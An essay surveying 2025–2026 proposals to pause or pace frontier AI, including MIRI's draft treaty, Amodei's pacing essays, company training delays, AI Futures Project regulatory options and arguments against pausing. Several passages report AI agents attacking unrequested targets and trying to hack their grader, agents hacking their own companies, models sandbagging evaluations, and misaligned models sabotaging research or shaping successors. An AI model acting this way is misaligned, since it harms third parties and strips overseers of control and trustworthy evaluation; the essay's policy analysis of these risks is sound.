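Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. The limit would cover both total memory and speed, and would apply to chips in one place as well as chips in different places that have fast connections or work on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Owners of larger clusters would keep their chips, but inspectors would have access to them. Big data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters over the limit might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely.

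Officials would start with the biggest clusters, monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. A few very large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, so the early steps would cover most of them. The main text gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, which looks unrealistic because an appendix allows two years just to find the clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

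Manufacturers could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track each one from the factory to a declared site. A factory that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making them. The United States and China could also agree to cap annual production, so that no country builds up a stockpile and then leaves the treaty. The world's stock of chips could still grow, but restrictions on research into chip design and manufacturing would keep the chips from getting much better.

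The proposal keeps the factories open mainly because existing AI is useful and on the assumption that governments can track the chips. Open factories also give countries a reason to join, since members can buy AI chips while sellers would normally have to refuse outsiders. The disadvantage is a short breakout time, which is how long a party that breaks an agreement would need to build the forbidden AI. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country would first have to spend years rebuilding both. If the chips still exist, a government could expel the inspectors and start training at once. With 100,000 H100s, it would pass the legal limit in under three hours, although a dangerous model would presumably take much longer. The proposal expresses doubt that a longer breakout time is worth switching off the world's AI chips. It relies on other governments noticing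 a violation and acting quickly, and a chip moratorium looks considerably safer on this point.

### Restricted research

The authors say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because better algorithms would force inspectors to look for smaller clusters every year, until even ordinary home computers could be dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate the authors cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of normal progress. Researchers might also find an approach outside deep learning that needs few chips or none.

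The treaty would restrict research into training methods that greatly increase the capability of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing power it needs, and into methods for spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites. Officials would class each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor research on controlled topics and make it available for international review. Nobody could do, fund, teach or publish research on prohibited topics. Scientists could freely develop AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, as long as their work did not advance general abilities.

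The draft leaves most of the hard decisions about which research to restrict to a Research Controls division within the technical body. This is probably unavoidable, since nobody can list in advance the discoveries that would matter, but researchers would have trouble knowing what was legal. The main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An AI research ban would probably face the same constitutional challenge from many more people.

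The number of leading experts would be small enough for governments to keep in touch with them. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Many would lose their jobs, and the authors suggest that incentives could help keep them from illegal work. They cite an international centre, founded in 1994, that gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work. They concede that a few people trying a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

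### The council and enforcement

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a change to the treaty. Under the council, the technical body would track chips, test models and update the limits. Its director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, probably could not sign as a state. Under the proposal, it could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

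Requiring consensus makes the agreement hard to weaken, but it also means that either China or the United States could block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. The draft also has both countries run their own intelligence efforts, and refusing an inspection would itself arouse suspicion, but the refusal would not reveal what was inside the building.

If a country or company tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacking state would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat was over, and it could not annex territory. The council would review the attack, and other members would agree not to retaliate if the attack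 met the rules. All this would also apply to countries that never signed. The proposal cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. The explicit threat of force might deter a small country, but either leading member would probably risk a much larger war by bombing the other's data centres.

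### Stages that depend on political will

The authors did not expect governments to sign this treaty in 2025. In an appendix, they describe one way governments might come to sign it, as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

In stage one, the American and Chinese leaders jointly declare that they will not use AI in certain ways, including being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both governments start tracking chips and AI research and share limited information. They also fund early work on verification and sound out other countries.

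In stage two, senior officials set up secure channels. Once a year, the two governments confidentially tell each other what their most consequential AI systems are for, what they can do and which hardware they use. They also give notice before major training runs and deployments. More countries begin to disclose their data centres voluntarily.

In stage three, the two governments lead negotiations on binding limits, covering the training ban, chip consolidation, production monitoring and the research rules. They also test ways to check what chips are doing. The full agreement comes into force only in stage four. Stage five is the long halt, when researchers work on alignment and governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. In stage six, the world builds superintelligence, using what it has learned.

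In the MIRI scenario, each of the first three stages builds political will for the next agreement, but none limits chips, algorithms or training. All the restrictions then come into force together. The 2023 commenter instead orders the stages by the inputs to AI progress and assumes that governments are willing to start. A chips-first plan would begin to slow AI in its first stage, whereas under the MIRI scenario companies could keep training larger models for as long as the diplomacy took. The two plans could be combined if governments that reached stage three of the MIRI scenario stopped expanding chip production while they negotiated the remaining restrictions.

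Some pieces of the early stages exist. Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2024 not to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to AI (The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, 2026), and the draft's first stage builds on that agreement. After their September 2026 summit, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a system for reporting incidents, which resemble parts of stage two, if they work. Stage three looks a long way off. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of an essay in Foreign Affairs, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of AI.

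Legislators have shown more interest. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that in September 2026 Alex Sobel introduced a British bill to prohibit superintelligence, with cross-party support, and that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced similar legislation in America. Miotti runs a group that campaigns for such bans, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. MIRI argues that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss, and that governments should have a plan ready.

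### Costs, and the risk of authoritarian rule

The authors concede that their agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would lose whatever benefits more capable AI could have brought. The United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could expose military or commercial secrets.

They also consider the objection that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, since it would concentrate AI hardware in fewer places and give officials new powers to monitor training runs and track researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because a private company, perhaps working with a government, may build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, between one and ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give countries time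 to set up institutions to prevent that. They add that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts some research and carries out extensive surveillance, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control would limit abuse.

The reply is reasonable if superintelligence is close and controllable. But the authors think the first superintelligence would probably not be controllable. In that case, the alternative to their agreement is extinction, and the comparison with dictatorship matters less. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away, or that several competing companies will build it, has more reason to worry about the new powers. Shared control is also an odd safeguard when one of the two governments is authoritarian, since a French university would need a Chinese official's approval to train a model with 10^23 FLOP.

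### What 2026 has strained

Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to come before AI could automate AI research. They noted that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by being run. Inspectors could therefore focus on detecting training, which is much easier than judging what a model is working on. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing more work than its human researchers. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, governments would now have to control inference too, with more invasive measures than the draft treaty contains.

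The draft's lenient treatment of existing models has also become riskier. When MIRI explained the draft's limits in November 2025, it judged that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Since then, according to Trager, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Tencent and other companies have found that their agents hacked the companies themselves, outside businesses and governments. Under the draft, the models behind those agents would remain legal, and their owners could refine each one with up to 10^23 FLOP. Negotiators would now have to decide which existing models are safe to leave in use, a decision MIRI could largely avoid in 2025.

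The training limits have lost some of their safety margin. If methods become three times as efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 achieves about as much as 3 × 10^24 FLOP did when the draft appeared, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. The draft allowed for a year or two of such progress, so the limits may still be low enough, but negotiators would have to divide them by three to restore the original margin. Reducing the permitted cluster by the same factor would take it from 16 H100s to about five, and according to the draft, even clusters of 16 would be hard to find. Limits on training also miss the gains from letting a finished model reason for longer. The draft noted early signs of these gains in 2025, and *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at the institute, examines what they mean for the agreement.

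In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", a claim that was easier to believe in November 2025. Chip tracking and the ban on large training runs could probably still work with lower limits and more inspectors. The plan's weak point is that it lets people keep running every existing model for almost any purpose. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* warned in 2025 that plans for a later halt would be harder to carry out, restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

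## Slowing the frontier instead of stopping it

MIRI's treaty would halt large training runs at once, but some people in the 2023 debate about pausing preferred to wait. They reasoned that a company or country can pause without falling behind its rivals only for as long as its lead lasts, so it should save that time for the last stretch before AI becomes dangerous. They also expected alignment research to achieve more at that stage, partly because the models could help with it. Scott Alexander's account of the debate calls this a surgical pause.

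The difficulty is that nobody may recognise the moment. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the change. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The change is also hard to see in released models alone, but clear once the data include models that Anthropic uses only internally, which most outsiders can't test.

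The AI Futures Project expects the same problem with a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its forecasters' median dates for reaching it run from 2027 to 2030. They are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by then. But they warn that by the time people agree AI has reached the milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind.

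One answer is to choose the trigger in advance. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest specifying thresholds at which automated AI research would probably pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that pacing is worth its drawbacks, but they say their version would be impossible to carry out without preparation now. Setting a threshold in advance would at least spare politicians from having to pick one during a crisis, though someone with access to unreleased models would still have to measure the right thing.

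### Amodei's two essays

Pacing could start earlier than a full stop because it requires less at any one time. Amodei argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

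Amodei proposed three steps, though he did not insist on their order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

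In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. He proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
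- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- For the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

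States could set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied with the law could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness.

Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would find out if it weren't. Mowshowitz supports the proposals on risk assessments and testing, but doubts they would constrain a company that wanted to get around them. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy a California law and a separate one of its own.

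The waiting period is more concrete. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction. His target is "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon. Companies have used AI for years to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on their chips, so a rule against any use of AI in AI research would forbid a lot of ordinary work. A waiting period avoids the need to separate that work from recursive self-improvement, at least for models that have completed the wait.

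### What the companies have delayed

OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest run. On 30 November, it said in a statement that it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest model for safety work, and that this had significantly hurt its competitive position. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI dated that pause to September, so it is unclear whether it was the same as the August halt.

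Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal, and said no incident had prompted the decision. If it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other staff due to follow. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. It has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

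Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project instead measures its effect on dangerous capabilities, and estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it postpones them by a median of only two to three days.

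The estimate comes from the group's model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them. The forecasters modelled a six-week stop to pretraining while research and development continued, and estimated how much it would delay dangerous capabilities. In the model, the continuing research makes up for more than 90% of the 42 days lost. Researchers can keep improving algorithms with smaller experiments and help from existing models, so the delayed training run uses better methods than it would have used in November.

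Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research is continuing, but he expects it to offset only part of the delay. Lifland thinks the model underestimates the delay by a small amount. Even five times the model's estimate would be only 10 to 15 days. The delay is still useful because Anthropic is using the time to protect its weights, and if they were stolen, it could lose much more than six weeks of its lead. But anyone who wants dangerous AI to arrive later will have to restrict research as well as large training runs.

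Outsiders can't check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, and that only the company decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing had already disclosed the delay to investors and gave its length as "more than a month". A false statement there would be a legal risk, which is some reason to believe the company did postpone something.

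Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei has said that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Holding back a release is different from pacing, because a company can keep improving the model and using it in research before releasing it to the public.

### Four options for American regulation

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project published four options the United States could use on its own.

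| Option | Rule | Suggested figure |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | All computing power serves outside customers | 100% |
| Computing-power minimums | Fixed shares for outside customers and for published safety research | 70% and 25% |
| Age limit | AI research may use only models that finished training some time ago | At least 9 months |
| Risk ceiling | Independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe | Under 1% a month |

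The group would start with the simplest rule and move towards rules that would do more good but are harder to run well. It would impose either the computing-power minimums or the age limit, but not both. Its forecasters worked out the proposals in about a week and call them tentative. They think the government could impose some pacing immediately, with little preparation, by using auditors who have extensive access to the companies.

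Even the full pause would not stop all progress. Companies might have stockpiled AI-generated training data beforehand, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

### Dividing up computing power

Under the computing-power minimums, a company could use at most 5% of its computing power to improve capabilities. The 70% reserved for customers would keep revenue coming in. Companies could try to get around the 5% limit by selling access to another firm, which would use the model to generate training data and sell the data back. They could also train on records of what their customers did. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient to enforce the rule if the penalties were harsh enough, though auditors would be better.

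The 25% for safety raises a harder problem, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. A company knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does, so it could label almost anything as safety work. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results instead of asking officials to judge the purpose of the research. A company that used this share for capabilities research would then be funding work that its competitors could use for free.

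Requiring companies to reveal the code behind a safety experiment may also discourage them from running it on their best models and methods, which most need study. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum share of 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and allowing exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design. Regulators could adjust the rules until they produced useful safety work, then raise the share to 25%. The group's forecasters think a trial with a minimum of 5 to 20% would be worth running now.

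They modelled the rule as taking effect once companies reached Automated Coder, and assumed that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, bringing the effective share for capabilities to 10%. Progress slows, but companies gain most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. For example, if AI at full speed takes 12 months to get through the first part of takeoff and 3 months to get through the second, more dangerous part, halving the speed of research adds 12 months to the first part and only 3 to the second. The group wants most of the extra time to come late in takeoff, because the risks are higher then and the AI systems are more useful for alignment research.

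Regulators could vary the shares to correct for this if they could measure capabilities reliably. The group suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many tests, with some tests kept private so that companies can't prepare for them. A company might train its models to score badly on these tests. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, or by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it trained models to underperform.

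### Limits on using AI for AI research

The age limit has its largest effect when progress is fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest one. When models improve slowly, the older model is nearly as good, so a company loses little by having to use it.

A toy calculation shows the size of the effect. Let C(t) be the capability of the newest model at time t, and suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its capability. A company that must wait a time w before using a new model then progresses at the rate

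dC/dt = k × C(t − w)

where k sets the speed of research. If capability would otherwise double every 12 months, a 60-day wait stretches the doubling time to about 13 months. If it would double every month, the same wait stretches the doubling time to about two months, which halves the speed. A nine-month wait lengthens the 12-month doubling time to about 17 months and the one-month doubling time to more than four. In reality humans do part of the research and experiments need chips, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but the pattern should hold.

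The AI Futures Project's full model predicts shorter delays than many readers of Amodei's essay probably expected. Lifland assumed that a 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model, an assumption he calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

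| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model companies are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. They conclude that Amodei's proposals, as they stand, would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for.

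For now Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version, as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for two weeks in research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, and it may lengthen the wait over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates the benefit by assuming that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it:

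6 × 14 = 84 days

He thinks the number of generations may well be too high and considers the offer very inadequate. He also argues that a company at risk of destroying the world should accept any delay it can get, even if its competitors don't. Amodei would wait 60 days or more only if the law required everyone to do so. Lifland views the 14-day wait more favorably. He estimates that keeping to it throughout takeoff would do more than the six-week training delay, and says it would give Anthropic practice with the method.

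Practice matters because the rule exempts safety and security work, so someone has to decide whether a given experiment is meant to improve safety or capabilities. Anthropic currently makes that judgement itself. Tech Trenches compares this to giving a coding agent written rules, which it may ignore, instead of building the restriction into the software. Under the AI Futures Project's version, auditors would check what each model was working on. The group would drop the safety exemption if companies abused it.

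Its proposed limit of nine months is three to four and a half times as long as the wait Amodei wants in law. Compared with the computing-power minimums, it would allow faster AI progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones, which the group prefers. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its aims. The public would usually get to use a model before it started helping to build the next one, so governments and businesses would see new abilities earlier. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have less reason to object, because the rule would change little if they are right.

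### Ceilings on capability or risk

Amodei's fifth principle is that the law should stop a company at a capability threshold until its safety work catches up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes the condition for blocking a model as reaching a threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A few hours after his second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar measure, a movable limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each new capability threshold, and the limit would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the cost of humanity's control over its future.

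OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a way to measure where a limit should lie. He would base it partly on perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a test text of N tokens, it gives each actual next token a probability p before seeing it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

Developers would promise not to build models with a perplexity below a certain value until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Better models have lower perplexity. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8.

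Pachocki names several problems. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and a regulator cannot tell from a given value what the model can do. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go. The measure also misses improvements made after pretraining, which matter more as companies do more of their training at that stage. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. For example, a developer could probably build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would pass the test because it predicts ordinary text badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still welcome the limit as part of a larger set of rules, and think it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

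The AI Futures Project's risk ceiling depends on such arguments. Independent assessors would examine a company and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. Their weighted average would have to stay below a legal limit. For illustration, the group supposes that development at full speed would take 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A good system of risk ceilings might reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group works out an average limit of roughly 1% a month for each. At that rate the risk reaches 40% in about 17 months:

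1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

If the ceiling slowed development enough to extend the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. Regulators would therefore have to lower the limit as development slowed, or companies could take on enough additional risk to cancel the benefit of the extra time.

These numbers are far higher than other industries allow. The group notes that American aviation rules permit at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The ceiling is attractive because a company could meet it by making its work safer instead of just waiting. The company might switch to an algorithm that is easier to monitor, even at ten times the cost, or withdraw a model it had caught trying to influence the training of its successor.

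But the science of estimating such risks hardly exists. METR's assessments of AI companies are among the most thorough, and even its risk report contains no numerical estimate. Companies would press the assessors for lower figures. A government could also use the system to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that a judgement about risk was biased. Abuse would be easier to spot with a limit on computing power, because it applies to every company in the same way.

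The AI Futures Project originally called the risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system. By December it argued that pacing based on safety cases was not the right method for now, and Lifland preferred limiting how much computing power companies use for AI research over Amodei's capability thresholds. This seems right while assessors have so little evidence, because a regulator can check whether a company used 5% of its computing power for research much more easily than whether it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

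### How much time one country can buy

All four options would bind only American companies, so China's progress limits how long they could last. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months. Much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training on the outputs of better models, and from algorithms discovered in America. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would need about a year to catch up.

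ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar result. It estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American work. The article compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. It concludes that restricting computing power or the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

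Theft could change these figures in either direction. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing ahead may give China better models to steal. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman. But it expects a domestic slowdown to provide a year or so of extra time at most, unless China chooses to regulate as well. Its forecasters think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and they want an international agreement to achieve that.

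### AI 2040: Plan A

The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, set out such an agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group's scenario from the previous year ended badly for humanity. In the new plan, the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the pause lasts a couple of years, while people keep using existing AI and the economy grows at an unprecedented rate.

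In Plan A, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. The two governments restrict training by refitting chips so that they can run models but not train them. If engineers can make this work, it should be much quicker than waiting for the new chips that the hardwired pause requires. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.

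Research continues, but everyone has to publish it. The group expects this to make verification easier, bring more people into discussions of safety and discourage capabilities research, since a company would have to share every advance with its competitors. MIRI's treaty would instead ban publication of the most dangerous research. Publication reduces the advantage a secret project could gain over everyone else. But if the agreement collapsed, every country would already have the best published methods.

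The agreement could also create an overhang of computing power, which the group calls "dry tinder". The group proposes mutually assured compute destruction, under which both sides would lose their AI hardware if the agreement broke down. The 2023 commenter would have dealt with the same danger by halting chip production at the start, which requires no threat but gives up the benefits of the extra chips.

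The group thinks an international agreement could last for years and potentially decades. That would give governments time to develop risk assessments good enough to decide how fast to let AI improve. Domestic pacing probably could not give them that time. Semafor's columnist finds the plan's economics appealing but compares its politics to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside greed and self-interest. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis and that others might write something more persuasive.

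By December the group felt more urgency about what should happen before any deal. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate hard for Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down. A surgical pause would save the American lead for the last stretch before AI becomes dangerous. Lifland would use some of that lead now for a chance at an agreement, which would leave less for later if China refused.

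## The case against pausing

Lifland proposes that the United States stop first and negotiate afterwards. Many opponents of a pause expect whoever stops first to lose influence over how everyone else develops AI. Some would also oppose a worldwide pause. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, holds both views. She doubts governments can agree on a worldwide pause, and she thinks enforcing one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

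### Moving the work elsewhere

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a pause should be judged as real governments would probably adopt it, rather than as an advocate would design it. She expects that some Western countries would pause while other countries carried on. In that case, she argues, illegal labs in the pausing countries could train models on computers rented abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with foreign labs, perhaps working remotely. Governments outside the pause would invest more in AI to get ahead. AI would keep improving, though somewhat more slowly, and the people developing it would be less careful.

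She also thought the pause would become harder to enforce every year, as chips got cheaper and smaller. Safety researchers might need official permission for their experiments, which would slow them down. As other countries caught up, politicians would come under pressure to end the pause quickly, and she feared that a quick end could cause a sudden jump in capabilities.

David Manheim, who argued for regulation in the same debate, objected that nobody was proposing this. He wanted national rules as a first step towards an international agreement. Belrose answered that calling a pause a first step doesn't make an international agreement happen. Her objection is reasonable, and it also applies to the American pacing rules proposed in 2026.

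Her argument is weaker against plans that restrict chips. An illegal lab that rents computers abroad needs a country with enough of them, and Fithian estimates that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. A coalition that controlled chip exports could probably keep most other countries well short of frontier training for some years, although researchers who moved there would bring their knowledge.

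The debaters also disagreed about what past treaties show. Belrose rejected the chemical weapons ban as a precedent because advanced AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons to a country that had it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Manheim pointed to nuclear arms treaties and to the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that destroy ozone. Nuclear weapons seem the closest comparison. Treaties have helped limit their spread, but the great powers built them anyway. After the debate, Manheim thought a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued.

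In 2026 Scott Alexander made a related argument about companies. He supports working towards a global pause but opposes what he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He argues that if the companies most worried about alignment stop and their worried employees resign, but no agreement follows, the race will continue without them. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that a company needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. He also thinks that resigning in public clearly works as a warning. There is some evidence for this. Public worry rose sharply in September after an Anthropic employee resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with humanity's future. Amodei published his first essay within days, though the timing doesn't show that the resignation caused it.

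### Temporary bans that last

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate (not the Barnett who co-wrote the paper on chip moratoriums), worried that a pause could last too long. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date. He pointed out that some moratoriums end quickly and others never do.

| Moratorium | What happened |
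|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Scientists soon resumed |
| Some genetic screening in the United States, 2013 | Regulators lifted it |
| Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, 2014 | The government lifted it |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | A 1963 treaty turned it into a lasting ban |
| Human cloning and inheritable gene editing | Many countries still have bans |
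| Nuclear power in Germany, 2011 | A three-month measure became part of a complete phase-out |

Regulation can also amount to a ban that no one voted for. Building nuclear power plants is legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements.

Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause by default. If companies had to prove that a new model was safe, they might fail for decades, because a model could hide its intentions. The longer the pause lasted, the more governments would fear a jump in capabilities when it ended. People who expected to lose their jobs to AI would campaign to keep the pause.

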